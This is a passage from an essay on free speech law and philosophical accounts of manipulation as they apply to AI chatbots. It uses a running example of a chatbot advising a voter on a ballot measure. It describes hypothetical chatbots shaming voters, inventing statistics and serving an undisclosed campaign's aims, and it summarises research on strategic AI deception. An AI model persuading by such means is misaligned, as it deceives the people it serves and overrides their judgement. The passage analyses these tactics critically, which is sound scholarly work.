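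Sunstein's argument for protecting AI output rests on people's right to receive speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson add that people increasingly get information through AI systems, so protecting that right means protecting these sources. Barthold extends the point to rules that fall on developers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book on the shelves. A bookseller liable for every book would stock fewer of them, and customers would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. Similarly, a developer liable for every sentence its system produces might prevent the system from discussing whole subjects.

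These cases give people a right to hear things, which is different from a right not to be manipulated. One could even cite their trust in listeners against premise 1. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what it identified as safe and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. Tone, who works for the free speech group FIRE, approves of the result, because a reader isn't helpless before an idea the way a driver is before a sticking accelerator. Tone also cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case about a man who taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the taunter owed nothing to an adult in full possession of his faculties. By the same reasoning, adults can presumably cope with a pushy chatbot.

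Trusting people to weigh ideas makes most sense when they are given claims they can assess. The mushroom book was wrong, but a careful reader could have compared its claims with those in another book. Confidence in people's judgment doesn't justify pressure that works because the listener doesn't stop to assess it. The taunting case is harder to answer this way, since taunts are hardly arguments. But the court decided only whether the taunter had to pay damages. Most people would still think he behaved terribly, and a developer deciding how its chatbot should treat voters ought to hold it to a higher standard than avoiding legal liability.

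American law sometimes protects listeners by restricting speakers. Norton (2018), in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, agrees that the First Amendment can cover machine speech because listeners find it valuable, but points out that listeners' interests sometimes justify regulation. The government may ban misleading advertisements and forbid professionals to give clients or patients inaccurate advice. Norton would similarly let it regulate machine speech to protect listeners from coercion, deception and discrimination. Norton also complains that companies now use the commercial speech doctrine, which courts developed for consumers' benefit, to attack privacy and disclosure laws that protect consumers.

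### A right that could forbid regulation or require it

The philosopher Rubén Marciel, whose work Brown discusses, bases the right to information on two interests. Citizens have an interest in being informed well enough to argue for their own political views competently, and in their fellow citizens being informed well enough not to support harmful or unjust policies.

This right has two readings. On a laissez-faire reading, governments must leave information providers alone, because competition among them will inform people best. On the other reading, governments must act, perhaps by funding public media or making private media present different views fairly.

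Brown uses two imaginary laws in the Blog of the APA's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026) to show how much depends on how we interpret the right to information. One law bans chatbots that explain in detail how to build weapons, produce dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. The other bans any chatbot whose developer can't demonstrate that it is politically unbiased and offers diverse viewpoints on controversial issues. On the laissez-faire reading, both laws violate the right because they keep users from getting answers they are looking for. If the right requires governments to act, governments might owe their citizens both laws, so people who invoke the right against AI regulation may be giving a reason for regulation.

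Versions of both readings appear in American law. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made broadcasters give balanced coverage, because the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount". In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The Court had justified the broadcasting rules by the scarcity of radio frequencies. No similar scarcity limits the number of newspapers or chatbots, so *Red Lion* is weak support for a balance requirement on chatbots.

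From the standpoint of listener autonomy, the first of Marciel's two interests, a citizen's interest in being well informed, is a better reason to regulate than the second, an interest in one's neighbours not supporting bad policies. The first concerns the citizen's own judgement. The second concerns what the neighbours conclude, and a government that acted on it by keeping arguments from them would be doing what Scanlon and Strauss condemned. The right therefore gives stronger support to measures that add information, such as a public explanation of a ballot measure, than to measures that remove it. Even on the laissez-faire reading, the right doesn't stop a developer from deciding for itself that its chatbot shouldn't guilt-trip anyone.

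### Can a company wrong listeners as a censor does?

Someone might accept everything so far but reject premise 2. A government can fine or imprison people, and citizens can't easily switch governments. When it bans a leaflet, the ban applies to everyone. A manipulative speaker has only words, and the listener can walk away or ask somebody else. On this view, free speech theory is about the special danger of state power and doesn't apply to a chatbot that plays on people's guilt.

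Premise 2 doesn't require private manipulation to violate anyone's legal right to free speech, though. A burglar who reads your diary invades the privacy that your constitutional right against unreasonable searches exists to protect, even though that right only restricts the government. A private speaker can likewise override a listener's judgement without censoring anything. Strauss, at least, would struggle to deny this, because his case against censorship starts from the claim that an ordinary private lie wrongs the listener in this way.

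The difference in power still affects how serious the wrong is. The legal scholar Inyoung Cheong tried to narrow that difference in a 2025 talk described in CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*. Cheong argued that listeners have a right to form their ideas within a flow of information free from manipulation. American courts give some protection to captive audiences, people who can't escape a speaker, and Cheong suggested that users may already be captive to the speech of about seven major AI companies.

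"Captive" seems too strong, because a voter can close the chat window, use a competitor's chatbot or call the city clerk. An earlier paper, *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024), offers a better answer to the point about walking away. It stresses that people may not be fully aware of how an AI system is influencing them. The freedom to leave is of little use to people who don't know they are being influenced.

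That paper also addresses the objection that a chatbot can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Cheong reports that Norton defines manipulation as covertly influencing a listener's decision for the speaker's advantage, which seems to require a speaker with purposes. Cheong does not require intent, because a system's training data and design can lead it to influence people in ways nobody planned. Whether or not this is called manipulation, a voter whose judgement the chatbot bypassed has lost the same thing even if nobody intended it.

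### Whose expression would a limit restrict?

Premise 3 depends partly on whether a chatbot could have an interest in expressing itself. The philosophers John Basl and Joseph Bowen argue that only something capable of well-being can have rights, that only conscious beings are capable of well-being, and that AI is not conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, and that the uncertainty will last. Brown notes that one might then give them rights just in case. The legal scholar James Garvey argues that people, like machines, say a great deal that they haven't reflected on. Brown replies that people can at least reflect on what they say and take it back.

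Premise 3 can hold despite much of this uncertainty, because it requires only that no interest of the chatbot's outweigh the listener's claim. If a chatbot did have an interest in telling people what it thinks of ranked-choice voting, it could do so by giving its reasons. Even human speakers, whose interest in self-expression nobody doubts, don't need permission to bypass other people's judgement in order to be heard.

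The developer has a stronger claim that its expression is being restricted. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies could moderate posts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their guidelines to decide what to display. Brown thinks training a chatbot to send suicidal users to professional help is at least as expressive. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that a company can use AI to guide the creation of speech to match its own preferences and ideology. At a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Barthold said that developers also make expressive choices about a chatbot's sense of humour and how hard it pushes back. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't.

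The legal scholar Peter Salib rejects the whole approach in the *Washington University Law Review*. Developers build language models to produce almost any statement, including ones the developers have never thought about and would reject. He argues that the output is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. It isn't the user's speech either, since users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. And it can't be the AI's own protected speech, because the Constitution currently gives AI systems no rights.

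Salib still sees limits on the government's power to regulate AI outputs. If courts treat the output as speech by someone without rights, listeners still have an interest in hearing it, but a government interest that is, in the words of *Mandel*, "legitimate" and "bona fide" would be enough to justify regulation. If courts treat a chatbot as a tool for producing speech, they should apply a more demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. Both tests are easier for the government to pass than those for protected speech. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily, and thinks rules against false and deceptive ones would need more careful drafting.

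The comparison with parents works better for some outputs than for others. Developers have no view on most of the questions people ask. But Cheong cites media reports that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, avoided criticising Chinese policies but readily criticised other countries. A company that steers its system that closely on a subject begins to look more like a newspaper with an editorial line than like a parent.

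If *Moody* does protect developers' choices about how their chatbots talk, it would protect a choice to keep them from manipulating people as much as a choice to let them. The protection also wouldn't make manipulation right, just as a newspaper's right to print a slanted story doesn't make the story fair. Developers would lose very little by having their chatbots refrain. A company that wants its chatbot to defend ranked-choice voting can have it explain how vote-splitting works without suggesting that decent neighbours all agree.

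Brown mentions the test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), under which expressive conduct must be intended to convey a message that an audience would recognise. This test makes the case for protecting manipulation look even weaker, because a technique that works only while the listener fails to notice it is hard to defend as a message.

### *Garcia* and the cases of 2026

The best-known American ruling on whether chatbot output is speech did not settle the question. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate, sexualised exchanges with a companion chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and the company replied that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot produced. Garcia's side answered that words are speech only if they reflect a human intention to communicate. According to the National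 Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, her side cited a court's refusal to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the company could rely on its users' rights, but declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She let claims about defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Dobson Santiago thinks she put too much weight on the question about the machine. The court in Blackie's case didn't consider whether somebody who wanted to hear the cat had rights, even though the cat itself may have had none.

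Taking the listener's side doesn't settle such cases, however. Dobson Santiago worries that if a user's right to receive output triggered strict review of every regulation, Garcia and every plaintiff after her would lose. Dobson Santiago proposes protecting the ideas and information that a chatbot conveys but not its functional design, and admits that this distinction is weakest where it matters most. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design defect is what the chatbot says. A law against guilt-tripping voters would raise the same problem, because a judge would have to examine political sentences to enforce it. A developer can retrain its own system without requiring a judge to do this.

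Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reports that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance by July 2026. The article cites a tracker that counts nearly a hundred liability cases against AI developers. In one of them, a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

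The closest new ruling concerns social media. In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block a state law that restricts children's access to personalised feeds, which use algorithms to predict what each user will find engaging. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is highly critical of the decision, quotes his finding that the companies had failed to show "at this stage of litigation" that their feeds were expressive. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), by contrast, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. Brown agrees that prediction can be expressive, and imagines a local editor who prints whatever readers will enjoy because the editor thinks they deserve a good time after work. If courts extended Davila's reasoning to chatbots, a developer who trained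 a system merely to keep people talking might have a weaker free speech claim than one who trained it to follow chosen principles.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two more cases, both against state laws, though neither is about how chatbots persuade people. It sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the law is on hold, but the pause doesn't decide that claim. In California, xAI is challenging a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A court refused to block the law, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports, and the case is now before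 a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the free speech organisation's brief in the case, which supports a relaxed standard for such laws because accurate information about a product helps the people who use it.

### When a few companies hold back

Premise 4 is most plausible when a chatbot is talking to the person it might influence. If the chatbot leaves a guilt trip out of its answer to a voter, nobody loses a chance to speak. But people also use chatbots to help with their own writing. A campaign volunteer who asks for a rousing speech and is refused can still write one, but has lost some help in reaching other people. Philosophers disagree about how far text that a chatbot writes for a user counts as the user's own speech. The argument is stronger if it covers only how a system influences the person it is talking to, and the writing people do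 with its help is considered separately.

A more troubling objection is that developers' restraint could become a kind of censorship. If a handful of companies answer most people's questions about politics, what those companies keep their systems from saying could matter more than any city council's ban. Brown describes a similar worry about social media. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that companies controlling public forums have a moral duty to be as neutral as free speech principles require. Brown adds that making a post very hard to find can be as bad for its author as deleting it. Chatbots could also make an argument hard to find, by mentioning it only when a user asks for it by name. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama reviewed companies' policies for generative AI and concluded that the restrictions already go well beyond what international human rights standards justify.

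This objection is strong against limits on which ideas a chatbot will discuss, but much weaker against limits on how it argues. Suppose a voter asks for the best case against ranked-choice voting. If the chatbot refuses or gives a feeble version, it keeps an idea from the voter. But it can give the case at full strength without calling the voter a fool for hesitating, and leaving out the insult withholds nothing the voter could have weighed.

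Some risk remains, because people notice manipulation more readily in arguments they dislike. A company whose staff mostly favour the measure might sincerely see opponents' warnings as fearmongering and supporters' warnings as candour. A rule meant to restrict only methods of persuasion could then screen out ideas too. The obvious precaution is to give the chatbot the same kind of argument for each side and see whether the company's rule treats them alike.

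### Why the theory supports only limits on means

Developers who worry about AI persuasion could adopt a simpler rule and train a chatbot to hold back whenever its arguments are changing too many minds. They would then be withholding arguments for fear that people would believe them, and listener theories say a government may not act for that reason. In the ballot-measure case, the chatbot might first leave out the clearest explanation of how vote-splitting lets an unpopular candidate win, because good explanations tend to convince people.

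A rule against arguing for a particular side fails for the same reason. It would decide in advance which conclusion voters should reach, and the only way to enforce it would be to keep that side's reasons from them. This holds even if the forbidden view is unpopular or the developer sincerely thinks it dangerous, as the council did when it banned the leaflet.

The remaining option is to limit the means of persuasion. A limit on guilt-tripping or fabricated evidence doesn't depend on which side the chatbot is arguing for, and a developer can apply it without knowing how many people the chatbot has convinced. It also doesn't deprive voters of anything they could have used to make up their minds. Measuring how much a chatbot changes people's views can still provide useful evidence. If bad reasons change their views as much as good ones do, something other than the reasons is probably persuading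 them, and the developer should find out what it is.

A developer can have reasons other than listener autonomy for limiting a chatbot. It may refuse to give out Scanlon's recipe for nerve gas because people could use it to kill, a reason that has nothing to do with protecting the reader's judgement. But the developer can't use listener autonomy to justify keeping a political argument from voters on the grounds that they might accept it.

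Limits on means can still burden one side more than the other. If opponents of the ballot measure relied mainly on exaggerated fears about lost ballots, a rule against exaggerating fears would restrict them more than it restricted supporters. That alone wouldn't make the rule unfair, so long as the chatbot still explained any real risk of losing ballots. But if a developer's rule kept restricting the same side, the developer would have good reason to check whether it was really objecting to the method rather than to that side's position.

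## Telling rational persuasion from manipulation

A developer that wants to limit only how its chatbot persuades has to decide which methods count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about this. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025. De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announced a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other.

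Most accounts agree about hypnosis. They come apart over the things a chatbot might actually say. Suppose the voter asks what the ranked-choice measure would do and what people say for and against it, and gets one of these answers:

1. An open emotional appeal. The chatbot says that it wants the measure to pass, and that anyone who votes no should be ashamed to face their neighbours.
2. A true but one-sided case. The developer has told the chatbot to find the best true arguments for the measure. It gives those and leaves out the opponents' arguments, although the voter asked for both.
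3. A fabricated statistic. The chatbot says that turnout rose by a fifth in cities that adopted ranked-choice voting. It has made the figure up.
4. An undisclosed aim. The chatbot gives an accurate summary of both sides. Unknown to the voter, a campaign chose this summary because it won the most votes in tests, and would have used a misleading one if that had won more.

### Influence that escapes notice

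Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment that shows the appeal of this account. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. A user who felt gloomy that week had little chance of tracing the mood to Facebook, and so couldn't allow for its influence. The account also separates manipulation from coercion, because someone who coerces, such as a mugger with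 a gun, wants the victim to notice the threat.

But people can sometimes tell that they are being manipulated. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike's behavior seems manipulative even if Janice knows exactly what he is doing.

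A defender of the account can reply that if Janice sees what Mike is doing, she can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, either he has coerced her or she has acted on a bad reason, as people often do. This reply assumes that noticing an influence lets you discount it. Klenk imagines a marketing expert, Zaire, who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

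Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under this account, a chatbot has not manipulated a voter who spots its trick, even though it did exactly what it would have done to a less alert voter. The natural remedy would then be to train people to spot tricks, which does not stop anyone from using them.

### Influence that gets around reason

A second idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make you buy a Coke without thinking about whether you wanted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that very few everyday tactics work like this. Even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about. Taken strictly, the account misses most manipulation, including the fabricated statistic, since a voter can reason flawlessly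 from a false number.

Defining manipulation as any influence that isn't rational is far too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does may influence a smoker without telling them anything new. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression, though one good suit is poor evidence of what they are usually like. Hardly anyone would call either of these manipulation.

Several philosophers have tried to defend the idea by saying that manipulation damages reasoning instead of avoiding it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need their victims to reason, because they use that reasoning for their own ends. This account fits the fabricated statistic well, but it requires a view about which reasons people ought to respond to. A voter might have selfish reasons to oppose the measure and moral reasons to support it. A speech that shifted the voter's attention from one set to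 the other would help the voter respond to some of these reasons and make it harder to respond to the rest.

Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In an earlier formulation, which Klenk quotes, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Of all the accounts, this one is closest to the values behind listener theories of free speech. Shame tends to end deliberation early, so the account explains what is wrong with telling voters they should be ashamed, even when it is done openly.

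Klenk objects that plenty of innocent influence doesn't engage reflection at all. If a friend screams because a car is coming, you jump without deliberating, but you have an excellent reason to jump. The word "sufficiently" has to exclude cases like this, and Klenk thinks it can do so only by relying on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. Sunstein might not mind much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts in his 2025 book that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept. He proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, for which a rough definition would be enough.

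### Influence that causes mistakes

Noggle, in a book also called *Manipulation* (2025), defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. In a 1996 version of the theory, the mistake was a belief, desire or emotion that fell short of an ideal, such as that beliefs should be true or that emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator on this view because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

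Pressure is harder to fit into this account, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hasn't obviously tricked anyone. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only when its target acts akratically, against their own better judgement. Giving in is then also a mistake, but one of will rather than belief. This would explain why people call both pressure and trickery manipulation.

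It isn't clear that the solution works. A parent who buys the phone may have sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money. That parent has made no mistake, but the nagging still looks manipulative. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the claim about akrasia may not convince everyone. He also raises the worry that a mistake doesn't seem like the right sort of thing to explain why people experience manipulation as a violation.

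Applying this definition in politics raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. If the chatbot describes the risk of lost ballots and the voter becomes frightened, the chatbot has manipulated the voter only if the fear is out of proportion. A developer would therefore have to decide how frightened of the measure a voter should be, which is uncomfortably close to deciding what the voter should think of it. False figures raise this problem much less often, because someone can usually check them without taking a position on the measure.

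### Careless influence

Klenk's own account defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. You act manipulatively if you use a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals to them any reasons they have for doing so. You don't need to hide anything or want to mislead anyone. The test is whether you would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons.

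Klenk applies this to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. They aren't manipulative if the company sends them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but they are if it sends them to increase the time people spend on the app, whatever those people's reasons. Mike's guilt trip and Facebook's experiment can both count as manipulation on this view, although the guilt trip was obvious and the experiment was hidden.

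Klenk's account also classes much of ordinary life as manipulation. Shopkeepers seldom care whether a window display shows you reasons to buy a coat, and parents often get small children into bed by whatever works. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. That answer is consistent, but it makes the account less useful to a developer, who could find that its chatbot manipulates people in Klenk's sense and still have to decide whether that was wrong.

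### How the accounts judge the four answers

The verdicts below depend on the strict sense of "bypassing reason" and on the assumption that the chatbot in the first example would have appealed to shame whether or not the voter had anything to be ashamed of.

| Is it manipulation? | Open emotional appeal | True but one-sided case | Fabricated statistic | Undisclosed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | If the voter couldn't easily notice the omission | Yes | Yes |
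| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Failing to engage reflection (Sunstein) | Yes | Mostly no | Unclear | No |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | If the shame is unwarranted | If the voter concludes that opponents have no good case | Yes | If the voter trusts the source too much |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The fabricated statistic comes closest to general condemnation. Sunstein's formulation doesn't clearly cover it, because the voter may reflect on the false figure as hard as on a true one. One could argue that giving people false information doesn't engage their capacity for reflection, but that isn't part of the formulation.

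Klenk's test gives a more surprising result in the one-sided case. A method passes if it reveals reasons for doing what the influencer wants, whether or not it reveals reasons against. A chatbot that gives three sound arguments for the measure and suppresses three sound arguments against it therefore passes. But the voter needed both sets to decide between yes and no, so the account has a gap from the standpoint of listener autonomy.

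The accounts divide differently over the undisclosed aim. The words are the same as those of an honest summary, so hiding the aim is barely objectionable if the test is what happens in the voter's mind. It is seriously objectionable if the test is what the voter can find out or what the campaign cared about.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

The campaign in that example has an aim, so it is clear whose carelessness is at issue, but often it isn't clear that anyone has an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. It could easily end up with tactics that its designers never thought of and that we would call manipulative if a person used them.

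Cheong rejects the response that the algorithm can't manipulate anybody because it intends nothing, but Noggle's earlier theory seems to imply it. As *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains, that theory defined manipulation as making someone's attitudes conform less closely to norms that the influencer endorses. A chatbot that endorses no norms couldn't manipulate a voter in this sense, even by inventing figures.

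Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, since most of them can't grasp cause and effect. If so, everything they do to influence us is careless, even accurately summarizing a ballot measure. A definition that condemns every answer doesn't show a developer what to fix. The premise that machines can't grasp cause and effect also looks dated for chatbots that can explain an argument and find its flaw, whether or not they understand it.

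Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks aiming to get your way and being reckless about how you do it is enough for manipulation. If people can manipulate without meaning to, a chatbot's lack of a settled intention is a weaker reason to excuse its behaviour than it first appears.

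Monti (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* to argue that chatbots aren't proper participants in a discussion, because they don't reflect on and revise the norms they act on. They still reshape the language people use to assess their own needs and wants.

Researchers who study AI persuasion need a definition of deception they can apply, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes two ways to get one. The first drops mental terms and counts any output as deceptive if it is false or causes false beliefs. This is simple, but it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that makes random errors about turnout from one that errs only when it helps a campaign. The second defines intent through behaviour or training. A system might use a tactic because it learned it from examples of persuasion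 in its training text, because training rewarded it for persuading people, or because it is following an instruction in the conversation. Jones and Bergen call deception strategic when it responds to rewards or instructions.

In 2023, the computer scientist Micah Carroll and co-authors took a behavioural approach to defining AI manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) reports that they characterised it by four aspects: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They tried to define intent in a way that doesn't depend on what, if anything, goes on in a machine's mind.

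In the ballot-measure case, one could ask whether training rewarded the chatbot for changing votes. One could also give it the same question under two instructions, one to inform the voter and one to win support for the measure, and see whether it invents figures only under the second. Other questions are whether the voter could have noticed and whether they ended up worse off.

Questions about incentives, intent, covertness and harm are useful, but persuasion can be objectionable even if the answer to some of them is no. An open appeal to shame can be manipulative even though it isn't covert. Listener theories also object to a chatbot tricking people into voting for an excellent measure, whatever the outcome. Incentives and intent matter most when deciding whom to blame and what to retrain.

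### A definition for AI outputs

El-Sayed and colleagues also make the most developed attempt to turn these ideas into something a developer could use. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, though Susser did not. Their paper is research, not company policy, but Jones and Bergen use a very similar scheme.

The scheme divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion influences a person's beliefs or actions in a way they can, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Deception is a kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs.

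El-Sayed and colleagues then define two kinds of output, rationally persuasive and manipulative. Both reach users in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

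Neither definition mentions intention or covertness, although the paper's general discussion of manipulation quotes Susser's definition, which includes both. Leaving them out makes sense for a text that nobody may have intended, because one can judge the words by their likely effects. The paper also distinguishes manipulation that people don't notice from manipulation that stirs up feelings they are aware of but that conflict with their considered judgement, so its account can cover the open appeal to shame.

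Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, and outcome harm is the damage that follows. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. In the paper's example, someone uses good evidence to persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither of you knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A means-based limit applies to process harm, so it would not restrict that conversation.

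The definition clearly rules out the fabricated statistic in the ballot measure example. The one-sided case is harder to classify because it provides relevant facts and sound reasons but may also misrepresent the state of the debate. Jones and Bergen also suspect that there may be no clear line when someone selects facts to support a case. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because real conversations mix them. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

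When a conversation mixes rational persuasion with manipulation, there is reason to judge the parts separately. A single score for the coach's whole session wouldn't show that the research is fine and the shaming is the problem, so a developer trying to lower the score might remove the research.

### Objections to the line

Some critics think the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is itself in the wrong place, which they see as a deeper problem than mixed cases. The obvious difficulty is how it treats emotion. Asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do appeals to their feelings, but it is also one of the oldest forms of moral argument. If ranked-choice voting really would lead officials to throw out thousands of valid ballots, a voter who felt nothing on hearing this would not have fully understood it.

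Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, is warier of emotion than most. The paper responds to the political theorist Corey Brettschneider, who thinks a democratic state should persuade its citizens to value freedom and equality, and may use rhetoric and emotion to do it. Fox argues that people hold a value autonomously only if they endorse it because of the considerations in its favour. Fox adds that values based on rhetoric are fragile, because citizens have little reason to keep them once the effect of the speech wears off. Fox would therefore let the state use non-rational persuasion only to make citizens aware of considerations they might otherwise have missed.

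That rule was meant for governments, but it also suits chatbots well. A chatbot could describe a pensioner who queued for an hour and had her ballot rejected over a marking error, if such rejections happen and the voter might not have thought about them. The story makes a real problem vivid, and the voter can then ask how common it is. Telling the voter to be ashamed draws attention only to the chatbot's disapproval.

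Framing is another problem, because even an honest surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their options, conclude that choosing a frame deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a good analogy in response. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a chatbot has to present arguments in some order, but its developer doesn't have to pick the order that wins the most votes and could vary it at random instead.

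The philosopher Neil Levy defends nudges more boldly, arguing that they give people reasons. When a surgeon chooses to say that 90% of patients survive, her choice may suggest that she considers the odds good, and a patient who takes the hint is responding to evidence about an expert's opinion. If Levy is right, a nudge need not bypass reason. But if the surgeon says the same thing only to fill operating theatres, the hint is false, and the patient has reasoned from an insincere recommendation. So even on Levy's view, it matters why someone chose the frame.

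Rational persuasion can also be wrong, even though it isn't manipulation. George Tsai has argued that giving people reasons can be paternalistic if you do it because you don't trust them to find or weigh the reasons themselves, and you intrude on thinking that was theirs to do. Suppose the voter says they would like to think about the measure alone, and the chatbot keeps offering excellent arguments. It hasn't manipulated the voter, but the voter can fairly complain that it intruded on their thinking.

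Sarah Buss denies that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators don't take away their victims' choices and usually depend on their victims to choose. This seems right about ascriptive autonomy, the right to decide for oneself, which a voter keeps and exercises even after hearing a statistic that a chatbot made up. Her argument is less convincing about descriptive autonomy. A voter who wants to raise turnout and votes for a measure because of that statistic has made their own choice, but has a worse chance of getting what they wanted from it.

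### What a rule can use

A developer can set rules against manipulation before philosophers agree on a definition. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often better to identify the particular feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. One such feature is inventing evidence, which a developer can prohibit without a theory of manipulation. Another is exploiting shame or fear that has no basis in the facts, although this takes more judgement to recognise.

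Klenk's test can help with that judgement if one applies it to the method rather than to anyone's state of mind, by asking whether the same method would serve the opposite conclusion equally well. Changing one word turns "You should be ashamed to vote no" into an appeal for the other side, and an invented turnout figure could as easily show a fall as a rise. The explanation of vote-splitting is harder to turn around because its force comes from how votes are counted.

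Checking whether a technique could serve either side needs some care. Clear writing could, but that shouldn't count against it because, unlike shame, it works through the reasons and usually makes a poor argument's faults easier to see. The check should also cover the whole answer. Every sentence of a one-sided case would pass, but the selection fails because anyone can make either side look unopposed by leaving out the other.

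Nothing is wrong with the wording of the fourth answer, the accurate summary that a campaign picked for its results. Any complaint the voter has would be about who chose the words and why, which the voter had no way of knowing.

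## Hidden purposes and what disclosure changes

The voter didn't know that a campaign had picked the chatbot's summary, and so lost the chance to decide how far to trust it. In Scanlon's account, autonomous people can rely on an expert if they have their own reasons to. This voter's reason for relying on the chatbot was the false impression that it was there to inform people.

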